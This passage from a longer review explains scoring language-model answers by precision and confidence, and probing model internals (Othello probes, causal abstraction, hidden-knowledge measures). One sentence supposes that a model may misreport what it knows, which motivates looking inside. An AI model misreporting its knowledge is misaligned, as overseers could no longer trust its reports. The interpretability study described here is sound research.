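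Ackerman and Goldsmith also found that people avoid absurdly vague answers. Someone with no idea when Disney released *Snow White* could be confident only of a range like "between 1880 and 1970", but few people would say that in conversation. In the experiments, people who knew little about a question often gave a more precise answer than their confidence justified. If the rules allowed "don't know", they could give that answer instead.

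### Marking against several correct answers

Language models are more inclined to give precise answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, describe asking ChatGPT several times when the academic Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three have the right year but the wrong day and month, since he was born on 1 December. An ordinary test would mark them wrong and give no credit for the year.

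Yona and colleagues proposed comparing each answer with a list of correct answers ordered from fine to coarse, a method they called GRANOLA, for "granularity of labels". If the question is where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters, the list might run "the Barbican Centre", "London", "the UK". An answer gets two scores. Its accuracy is 1 if it matches anything on the list and 0 if it doesn't. If the most specific answer it matches is number i on the list, its informativeness is

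exp(−λ(i − 1)),

where λ determines how fast the credit falls. With λ = 0.5, for example, the three answers about the school earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37. An answer that matches nothing earns 0.

To build a large test, they took an existing set of questions, looked up short descriptions of the people and places in Wikidata, an open database of facts, and had a language model write the coarser answers. This produced 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. They checked 124 of the questions by hand and found no false answers, but 6 per cent had a trivial answer, such as "a music label" when the question was which music label represents a singer, and 9 per cent had answers in the wrong order of precision.

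The paper also introduces a method for answering questions, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which samples several answers to the same question and then has a language model write the most specific answer consistent with all of them. From the three dates for Mark Bils, it should produce "1958". If the samples have nothing useful in common, it produces "I don't know".

The tested models were two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model of the time. Accepting coarser matches raised accuracy by only about 5 points for the models' ordinary answers, because these were nearly always precise, and by nearly 20 points for the aggregated answers. Since the same aggregated answers were marked both ways, the second increase measures how much correct information a test misses if it accepts only the most precise answer.

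Aggregation also did better than inviting the model to admit ignorance. The smaller version of PaLM 2 normally got half the questions wrong, and both methods reduced this to between 35 and 37 per cent. But the model declined to answer about 20 per cent of the questions when invited to admit ignorance, and only 7 per cent with aggregation. It gave correct but coarser answers to about 20 per cent of the questions with aggregation, compared with 5 per cent when invited to admit ignorance.

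The results for obscure subjects are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell steeply as the subjects became less well known when only the finest answer counted, but levelled off when coarser answers counted too. Yona and colleagues conclude that models still know something about obscure subjects, but in less detail. But they also point out that coarser answers are easier to guess. Someone who has never heard of a person with a Russian-sounding name can guess that the person was born in Russia, but could hardly guess the city.

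The informativeness score has a separate weakness because it depends on how many answers the list contains. For the actress Fiona Lewis, the listed birthplaces are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. "England" comes third and scores 0.37 with λ = 0.5. If Essex were not listed, it would score 0.61.

### Scoring the information in an answer

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, avoid this weakness by scoring how far an answer narrows the possibilities. For dates, they assume that the event could have happened on any day in a span of 1,000 years, with every day equally likely. A correct answer that narrows this to w years then scores

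G = log(1000/w) / log(1000 × 365).

A correct day scores 1, a correct year 0.54, a correct decade 0.36 and a correct century 0.18. Under the same assumption, the exact day has an entropy of about 18.5 bits, and the correct year supplies about 10 of them, or 0.54 of the total. The score is therefore the share of the domain that is known at the level of days, and adding another level between the year and the decade would not change the score for either.

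A wrong answer scores −1, however vague it is, and no answer scores 0. Ellinger and Groh call the average score, multiplied by 100, the utility, which can range from −100 to 100. Because the penalty is the same at every level of precision, a vague answer needs a higher chance of being right to be worth giving. Naming a day is better than not answering if that chance is above 50 per cent, but naming a century is better only if it is above 85 per cent, because a correct century scores just 0.18.

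They tested four open models: LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters), Ministral 3 (3 billion), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). The questions were about when and where 1,640 people from a Wikipedia list of important biographies were born and died. They set aside a tenth of the people for the final test.

Before training the models, Ellinger and Groh read the models' answers more coarsely, so that "14 March 1879" counted as "1879". When they read Ministral's dates only to the year, its accuracy rose from 38.36 to 74.53 per cent. About 36 per cent of its answers therefore contained the right year along with a day or month that was wrong or that the reference could not confirm. Ministral's answers were the same in both cases, so the rise came entirely from the change in domain level.

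Reading LFM's dates only to the century raised its accuracy from 13.84 to 87.11 per cent. Qwen's original answers were right 61 per cent of the time, and reading its dates to the year raised its accuracy to 83.96 per cent, which is still below LFM's score. A weak system can therefore look more reliable than a much stronger one when its answers are judged less precisely.

The utility score corrects this. LFM scored only 3.40 at the level of the century, compared with 29.25 for Qwen at the level of the year. Getting 87 per cent of the centuries right earns nearly 16 points, and getting most of the rest wrong loses about 12. Even a model that got every century right would score only 18. Another correction is to compare both models at the same level, ideally at several levels, as Goldsmith and colleagues did when they made every student answer both precisely and coarsely. This avoids having to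 decide how many points to deduct for an error.

### Training models to choose the level

Reading every answer only to the year discards the exact dates that a model knows. Ellinger and Groh therefore trained the models to vary their precision from question to question. They sampled 20 answers to each question and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of them supported. If 16 samples gave 1879 as a birth year but disagreed about the month, the training target was "1879". If the samples did not agree at any level, the target was "I don't know". Ellinger and Groh did not check the samples against the correct answers at this stage.

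The training sets reflected how consistent the models were. The target answer was an exact day for 89 of LFM's questions and 1,318 of Gemma's, and "I don't know" for 748 of LFM's and 105 of Gemma's. Ellinger and Groh also added a few questions from the GRANOLA test, using as the target the most precise answer that the model rated above 20 wrong ones.

The table gives the results for dates, with accuracy first and then utility. The middle column uses the level that gave each model the highest utility on the test itself, which makes it a demanding comparison.

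| Model | Original answers | Original answers read more coarsely | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 13.84%; −73.52 | 87.11%; 3.40 (century) | 55.97%; 3.49 |
| Ministral | 38.36%; −23.83 | 74.53%; 15.04 (year) | 69.50%; 29.59 |
| Qwen | 61.01%; 19.98 | 83.96%; 29.25 (year) | 70.13%; 37.50 |
| Gemma | 50.00%; −2.63 | 83.33%; 29.85 (year) | 62.58%; 15.52 |

For the three smaller models, training gave a higher utility than any single level did on both dates and places, though LFM's advantage on dates was negligible. These models seem to have learned to vary their precision rather than just become vaguer. On three other sets of questions, all four trained models were more likely to give a coarser answer than before where the original model had been less confident, which supports this interpretation. A control experiment with LFM also helps to rule out extra practice as the explanation.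 Training LFM on single answers of its own slightly lowered its accuracy on dates, to 12.89 per cent, while training it on the values its samples agreed on raised its accuracy to 58.18 per cent.

For Gemma, the largest model, training improved utility on dates, but keeping only the year from its original answers would have improved it much more. On places, utility fell from 19.21 to 16.52 after training, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Instructing the original model to answer only as precisely as its confidence justified raised utility on places to 33.03.

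Training also made some of Gemma's answers worse on new kinds of question, about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. Its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent, but Ellinger and Groh also compared the answers from before and after training, ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The original model's answer was better in nearly half of the comparisons and the trained model's in only 14 per cent. In most cases where the original model did better, it had declined to answer and the trained model had answered wrongly.

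One possible reason is that Gemma is consistent even when it is wrong. All 20 of its samples gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. All 20 also gave Nairobi, instead of Mombasa, as the place where Kenya's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, died. The trained model repeated both mistakes. Agreement among samples shows how strongly a model tends to give an answer, and that learned tendency can be just as strong when the answer is false.

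Requiring more agreement helps somewhat. On Ellinger and Groh's development questions, dates supported by all 20 of Gemma's samples had a utility of 35.66, compared with 26.37 for those supported by at least 16. But Urey's wrong year would pass even the stricter test, and more samples would probably not expose the error. Only a comparison with an outside source can expose it. Ellinger and Groh therefore used agreement to choose how precise the answers should be, and Wikidata to judge whether they were right.

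Other measures of a model's confidence have similar limits. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability a model assigns to a claim when it is presented as factual and when it is presented as not factual. Given one true claim and one false one, the resulting score ranks the true one higher about 78 per cent of the time in English and 69 per cent on average over eight languages. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

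Whether training improved the models also depends on how heavily errors should be penalized. If a wrong answer scores 0 instead of −1, all four trained models do worse than the originals on places, and Qwen also does slightly worse on dates. A user who can easily check an answer might reasonably prefer a model that guesses the exact city. For someone who has to rely on the answer without checking it, the trained Qwen is the better source.

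### Long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some much more certain than others, so a single level of precision for the whole text would be too crude. Google's demonstration introducing its chatbot Bard in 2023 included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific* that the claim would have been true without "very first".

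They developed a procedure, which they call selective abstraction, for making such changes automatically:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. It states how confident it is in each claim.
3. For each claim below a chosen level of confidence, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and states its confidence in those too.
4. It keeps the most specific version that reaches the chosen level, or drops the claim if none does.
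5. It combines the remaining claims into a new text.

To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count how many things of the same kind a claim could be true of. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The information in "born in London" is

1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39,

and "born in England" gets about 0.28. This is the same formula that Ellinger and Groh use for dates, with people in place of days. The uncertainty left by a claim is the number of people it fits, and a claim that fits only one person scores 1.

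Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 other long-answer questions. They compared coarsening uncertain claims, which makes them less precise, with deleting them. A stricter confidence requirement reduces errors but also removes information, so for each method they plotted the share of claims that Wikipedia did not support against the share of information retained. A smaller area under this curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. For GPT-5.2's biographies, the area was 11.64 with deletion and 7.49 with coarsening, a reduction of about 36 per cent. The average reduction across the five models was 21 per cent for biographies and 13 per cent for the other questions.

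Comparing texts that retain equal amounts of information answers the objection about vagueness well, because a method can't come out ahead just by retaining less information. The measure of information is rougher, since it adds up the scores of separate claims. If a text includes the claims that someone was born in London and that she was born in England, the second claim adds no information, but its score is still included in the total of 0.67 unless the program removes it as a duplicate. Goren and colleagues treat their Wikidata counts as a convenient approximation, not a general definition of information.

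*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method on a larger scale. GPT-5.4 answered 2,280 questions, and a program split its answers into 11,705 claims. For each claim, the program could keep the original, replace it with one coarser version or leave it out. A supported claim earned 1 point if original and 0.6 if coarser. An unsupported claim lost 1 point, and an omitted one scored 0. Huang and colleagues set the program's confidence thresholds on one part of the data and measured its performance on another.

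| What the program may do | Remaining claims that are supported | Specificity retained | Points per original claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold the whole answer | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Keep or delete each claim | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or delete each claim | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

Treating claims separately made a large difference, since withholding whole answers discarded more than a third of the detail. Coarsening claims scored only about 0.01 points higher than deleting them, but there was little room for improvement because most of the original claims were already supported. A program that always identified the supported claims correctly would have scored only 0.936.

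That small advantage also depends on the value of 0.6, which Huang and colleagues fixed in advance. A claim earns 0.6 whether a year or a century replaces its full date. A measure based on the possibilities that each version rules out, like the ones used by Ellinger and Groh or by Goren and colleagues, would distinguish the two.

### Lucky guesses

Weighting answers by their information stops a vague answer from earning as much as a precise one, but it doesn't show whether the model knew the answer or guessed it. Assuming that every day in 1,000 years is equally likely makes this problem worse. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people in a test died in the twentieth century. Someone who knows only this can answer "the twentieth century" every time and be right 60 per cent of the time. Each correct answer provides only log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 0.74 bits to anyone who knows that proportion, but it scores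 log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits under the assumption that all days are equally likely.

A penalty for errors discourages this strategy. With Ellinger and Groh's scores, it would average 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 ≈ −0.29, which is worse than not answering. But the penalty doesn't show which of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses. If a name or a title makes one century 95 per cent likely, guessing that century still has a positive expected score.

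A more direct correction is to subtract the score a competent guesser could get by seeing only the question. Usable information is measured in a similar way, by comparing a user's predictions with and without the record. Yona and colleagues partly addressed guessing by checking for answers that anyone could derive from the wording of a question. Ellinger and Groh compared their models with generic answers such as "the book was written by an author", which are always true but uninformative. Training raised the share of LFM's answers that were both correct and more specific than the generic one from 7 to 33 per cent, and Gemma's from 25 to 32 per cent. A stronger baseline would also use the hints in names and the mix of people in the test. Without one, good guessing could partly explain the levelling-off that Yona and colleagues found for obscure subjects.

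### What a hierarchy leaves out

A scale that runs from day to month, year, decade and century is a human convention, and some of what a model knows may not fit it. Suppose that a model knows that someone was born on 14 March but not in which year. It has narrowed 365,000 days down to 1,000, which by Ellinger and Groh's formula would be worth

log 365 / log 365,000 ≈ 0.46,

almost as much as knowing the year. But their hierarchy has no level for a day without a year, so the model would get no credit for it. The computer's microscopic traces would likewise get no credit from a test that asked only which half an object was in.

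The boundaries between groups can also separate answers that are close together. If ten samples give 1899 as someone's birth year and the other ten give 1901, the answers are only two years apart but share neither a decade nor a century, so Ellinger and Groh's procedure would train the model to answer "I don't know". The students in Goldsmith and colleagues' experiments did not have this problem, because they could place their ten-year interval wherever they liked.

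Places are harder to score fairly than dates. Ellinger and Groh found that naming a country leaves, on average, 32 of the 1,092 cities in their data, so every correct country scores 0.505. "Monaco" therefore scores no higher than "China", although it leaves far fewer possibilities. Counting the possibilities for each claim, as Goren and colleagues do, solves this problem, but the counts then depend on which entities Wikidata includes.

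One could avoid using a hierarchy by asking the model for the probability of each day or city. A score based on these probabilities would give credit both for the birthday without the year and for the dates on either side of 1900. Like the entropy weights in the questions about the apple, it would still ignore how much each answer matters to the user.

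## Judging what a machine knows from its internal states

A language model's probabilities for every day or city would still be output, and a model's output can be a poor guide to what it has stored. *Structured but Silent* (2026) lists several studies in which a model's internal states tracked whether a statement was true even though its text was wrong. A model may also misreport what it knows, which is why Flint wanted to look inside such systems.

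Researchers can look inside a neural network much more easily than inside a brain. They can record every number it computes, change any of them and let the network continue. But the numbers come without labels, so researchers still have to find out which facts they represent.

### Probes and their controls

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a small model that predicts some fact from these activations. Researchers build one as follows:

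1. They choose a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a word is a noun, a verb or something else.
2. They run the network on many texts and record its activations at one layer.
3. They label each recording with the right answer, which comes from people or from a separate program.
4. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the network.
5. They test the probe on recordings that it has not seen.

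A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score. A non-linear probe has an extra layer between the activations and the scores, so it can pick up more complicated patterns. The activations at the chosen layer are the system level, the set of answers is the domain level, and the probe is the limited user.

A probe may reach high accuracy by working out the answer itself, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network had done so. A word's activations usually identify the word, so a probe could learn that "walk" is usually a verb even if the network had learned nothing about grammar.

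Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the network can't have learned the random labels, the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scored 97 per cent on the real labels and 92 per cent on the random ones would have a selectivity of only 5 points, and its high score would be weak evidence about the network. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as non-linear ones and more selective.

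*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that other tests had suggested was the most selective of those compared, but it scored 74 per cent on random labels, only about 20 points less than on real ones. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. That doubt seems right, because any labelling of words is easier to learn from a network that keeps track of which word is which.

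Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They argued that probing is an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R, meaning the activations for a word in its sentence. Any probe q gives a lower limit on it:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R),

where H_q(T|R) is the average cost in bits of the probe's predictions. A better probe has a lower cost and so gives a closer estimate. On this view one should always use the best probe available, however complicated it is, and it makes no sense to ask whether the probe found the answer or worked it out.

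But if probing measures mutual information, it can't show what the network has contributed. The network computes R from the sentence S, so by the data processing inequality

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).

An ideal probe therefore finds no more information in the network's activations than an ideal reader finds in the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two words in context ever produce exactly the same activations, which makes the two amounts equal. The amounts would also be equal for an untrained network that kept all its inputs distinct. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a definition of how easy information is to extract, and usable information provides one.

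Pimentel and colleagues compared the activations of Google's language model BERT with a control that kept only the identity of each word. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, its estimate was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomly changing the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, and randomly changing the representations are equivalent controls.

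A good control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would rescue a direct answer when copied into it. Copying worked more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by using a state's position alone. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe could learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 of the main probes did better than probes trained on the shuffled labels, so they must have detected something besides position.

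### Othello

The best-known use of probes involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games. They gave it only the names of the squares in the order of play, without the board, the rules or the colours of the discs.

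After training, the network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It can't have done this by memorising games, because its preferred move was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time when Li and colleagues trained the network without the quarter of all possible games that begin with a particular opening move.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of the squares at every layer, little better than the 27 to 29 per cent for linear probes on an untrained network. Non-linear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for the untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

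Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly at three of the eight layers.

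| Probe and labels | First layer | Fourth layer | Seventh layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, theirs, empty | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The product m × t is then 1 when the disc is black and −1 when it is white. Suppose the activations contain m and t separately. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum am + bt, which is a + b or −a − b when the disc is black, and a − b or b − a when it is white. Both pairs average zero, so no choice of weights can put both black cases above both white ones. A non-linear probe can separate them because it can learn the product.

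The accuracies fit this explanation well. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square but did no better than chance on the colour of the discs would be right about 76 per cent of the time (0.53 + 0.47/2), close to the 75 per cent in the table.

"Mine" is related to "black" as Miller's word "Minnesotan" is to "rainy". A disc is mine if it is black and black is about to move, or if it is white and white is about to move. Once someone knows whose turn it is, the two vocabularies carry the same information about the board, but they differ in how much usable information they give a linear probe. The first experiments therefore showed only that a linear probe couldn't read the facts about black and white, not that the network lacked them.

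It makes sense for the network to keep track of "mine" and "theirs" because, in those terms, the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found some components in the network that drew only on the current player's earlier moves, and others that drew only on the opponent's.

Their baseline is less convincing. They report that a linear probe on an untrained network was right about 35 per cent of the time, but a probe that always predicted "empty" would do better. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" was already right about 91 per cent of the time after one layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures, and that such a probe works surprisingly well even on a network with only one layer. Some of the accuracy may come from facts that take little computation, such as which player first placed a disc on the square.

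Interventions provide stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" on a square to the activations at each layer, to turn the opponent's disc there into the current player's. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusted the activations step by step until a non-linear probe's output matched the altered board, averaged 0.12 errors. The network therefore used the information the probes had found.

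The network may not always need the whole board, though. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes represented the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a simpler method for positions with few empty squares. But even late in the game, altering the represented board still changed the network's moves as expected.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

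Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from single facts to whole algorithms. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the general theory, which also allows a match to be partial. A common test case is a task with two pairs of shapes. The network has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One hypothesis is that it first checks each pair and then compares the results. The test goes like this:

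1. Researchers write the hypothesis down as an algorithm with named variables, such as "the first pair matches".
2. They choose a reversible mapping that re-expresses the activations at some layer as a new list of numbers, and assign some of those numbers to each variable.
3. They run the network on one input, the base, and on another, the source.
4. They replace the base's numbers for one variable with the source's, translate the result back into activations and let the network finish.
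5. They make the same replacement in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

Suppose the base is a circle and a square followed by two stars. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the source, the first pair matches. Copying that result from the source into the base changes the algorithm's answer to "yes", and it should change the network's answer too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Researchers usually train the mapping to maximize this share and then measure it on new inputs.

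The result depends on which mappings researchers allow. A mapping could assign each variable its own neurons, but networks tend to spread information over many neurons. Most researchers therefore allow linear mappings, usually rotations, which pick out directions in the space of activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, however.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every reversible mapping is allowed, any network matches any algorithm for the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output, that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables, and that it solves the task. The mapping can then work like an enormous lookup table. In one direction,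 it identifies the input from the activations and looks up the algorithm's variables. In the other, it turns any combination of variables into activations that make the rest of the network produce the required output. As with Putnam's rock, the computation attributed to the system is then in the interpretation.

Sutter and colleagues then found such mappings in practice, using language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear mapping, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of the tests, although they couldn't do the task at all. This goes beyond the theorem, which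 assumes that the network solves the task.

Linear mappings were more informative. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. A non-linear mapping with eight layers, by contrast, was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes the linear result look more trustworthy, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear mapping may also have learned part of the task, since it sometimes did better than the model.

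In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply by accepting the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm it matches under some mapping, but they deny that every such match explains anything. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for arrows, provided that the child can tell up from down. A mapping fitted to the shapes and faces might not predict anything about arrows.

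One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this reply. The non-linear mapping did badly when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in the training sentences. But whether a test on new inputs catches a bad mapping depends on how those inputs differ from the training sentences, because the mappings for untrained models had already passed a test on unseen sentences with familiar names. Running the same procedure on an untrained network is another useful control, and it serves the same purpose as Aaronson's comparison of a chess program with and without the waterfall.

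### When a linear mapping misleads

Requiring the mapping to be linear doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes false matches that need only a linear mapping. Suppose two numbers describe a network's state after it reads the subject of a sentence. The number g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the network uses it. The number v determines the verb, which is plural if v is positive and singular if v is negative. All the subjects in the test are singular, so v is always −1.

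The variables u = g and w = g − v describe the same state. This mapping is linear and can be reversed with g = u and v = u − w. For "the man", u = −1 and w = 0. For "the woman", u = 1 and w = 2. If an experimenter copies u from "the woman" into the run on "the man" and leaves w alone, v becomes 1 − 0 = 1, and the verb becomes plural. Copying u the other way gives v = −1 − 2 = −3, and the verb stays singular. Both results fit the rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, although the network never uses gender to choose a verb.

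The 2026 paper reports that a trained mapping found a match of this kind in a real language model. A more worrying case involved an algorithm that someone might actually propose. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation found a variable that behaved like the carried digit. Replacing it with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Such replacements usually had the right effect. But when the researchers deleted the two directions that the mapping used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This suggests that the model wasn't using the variable to add, though it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

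The paper also offers a way to spot false matches. In a genuine match, the direction that separates the inputs also changes the output, as the researchers found for singular and plural subjects, whereas in the false matches the two directions were at right angles. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related point about the general theory: agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in a network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

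### Facts that a model doesn't say

Probes can also test whether a model has stored facts that it fails to express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start with a question and a list of plausible answers, some correct and some not. They give every answer a score, and then form all the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that way of scoring, is

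K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model knows a fact perfectly if K = 1. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to words, such as its probability of producing the answer, or of saying "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score may use the activations, and theirs uses a linear probe trained on other questions. A model has hidden knowledge if its average K is clearly higher with an internal score than with any external one.

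One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
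| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model knows the fact perfectly according to the probe's score, although it would usually answer "BMW". But K measures only the order of the answers. The probe gave even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being correct, and it scored "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". An absolutist could also say that K measures how many comparisons are correct, not degrees of knowing one fact.

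Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions concerning spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Average K was higher with the probe than with any external score for every model and every kind of question. The relative difference was 40 per cent on average, 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

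Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, so part of the gap is unsurprising. But judging whether an answer is true also requires only recognition, and the probe was more accurate than the model's own judgements too. The more serious worry is that the probe may detect which answers any language model would rate as plausible. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this by training one probe on a model's own activations and another on a different model's activations, then using both to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. On random samples of questions, the model's own activations didn't reliably give better predictions. On questions where the models disagreed, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. This supports the idea that a model has some information about its own answers that other models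 lack, but much less than the probe's raw accuracy would suggest.

A probe for truth may also pick up other signals. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from training, rather than whether its answer is true. When a false answer came from a strong learned association, the model's internal states looked much like those behind a correct answer. Gemma's consistently wrong birth year for Harold Urey may be an example. *GRADE* (2026) adds that internal states shift with features unrelated to the answer, such as the question's length and style.

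Larger models may have less trouble expressing what they have stored. *LUMOS* (2026) ranked many measures of knowledge for models of three sizes. For facts the models had seen in training, linear probing ranked 18 places above answer accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13 places above it in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter model the order reversed, and in one test accuracy ranked first and probing 23rd. A difference in rank only roughly measures the gap between what a model stores and what it expresses, but the trend suggests that Gekhman and colleagues' figures may not hold for much larger models.

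Even the best models sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared 13 models' answers to different kinds of questions about the same facts, without using probes. It concludes that the leading models have stored nearly all the facts tested and that their remaining errors are mostly failures of recall. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The gains were largest for obscure facts and for questions that reversed a fact's usual direction.

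*Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise found that reasoning let models give some answers they practically never gave without it, however many times they tried. Part of the benefit came from producing more text, which gives a model more steps in which to compute. Recalling related facts also helped, though invented ones made the final answer less accurate. What a model can say, and therefore which of its knowledge counts as hidden, depends on how much computation it may use before it answers.

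### Concepts without human names

All these methods begin with a fact that people can state and label. Nanda and colleagues could label discs as "mine" because they knew the rules of Othello and could reconstruct every board. A system trained on less familiar material may use categories that nobody has a word for. Flint's vacuum cleaner might predict a household's behaviour very well from variables that match no term in psychology. A linear probe for "annoyed" could then fail, while a more powerful probe could succeed because the probe itself computes annoyance from the vacuum's variables. If Wentworth is right that different systems converge on the same abstractions, such mismatches should be uncommon, but that remains to be shown.

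Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit that solves the task with two pairs by computing the final answer directly from all four shapes. The circuit also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses this record. The second pair matches exactly when the record and the final answer agree, so the circuit contains information about whether the second pair matches. Under a suitable mapping, it even implements the algorithm that checks the pairs separately, although it has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches.

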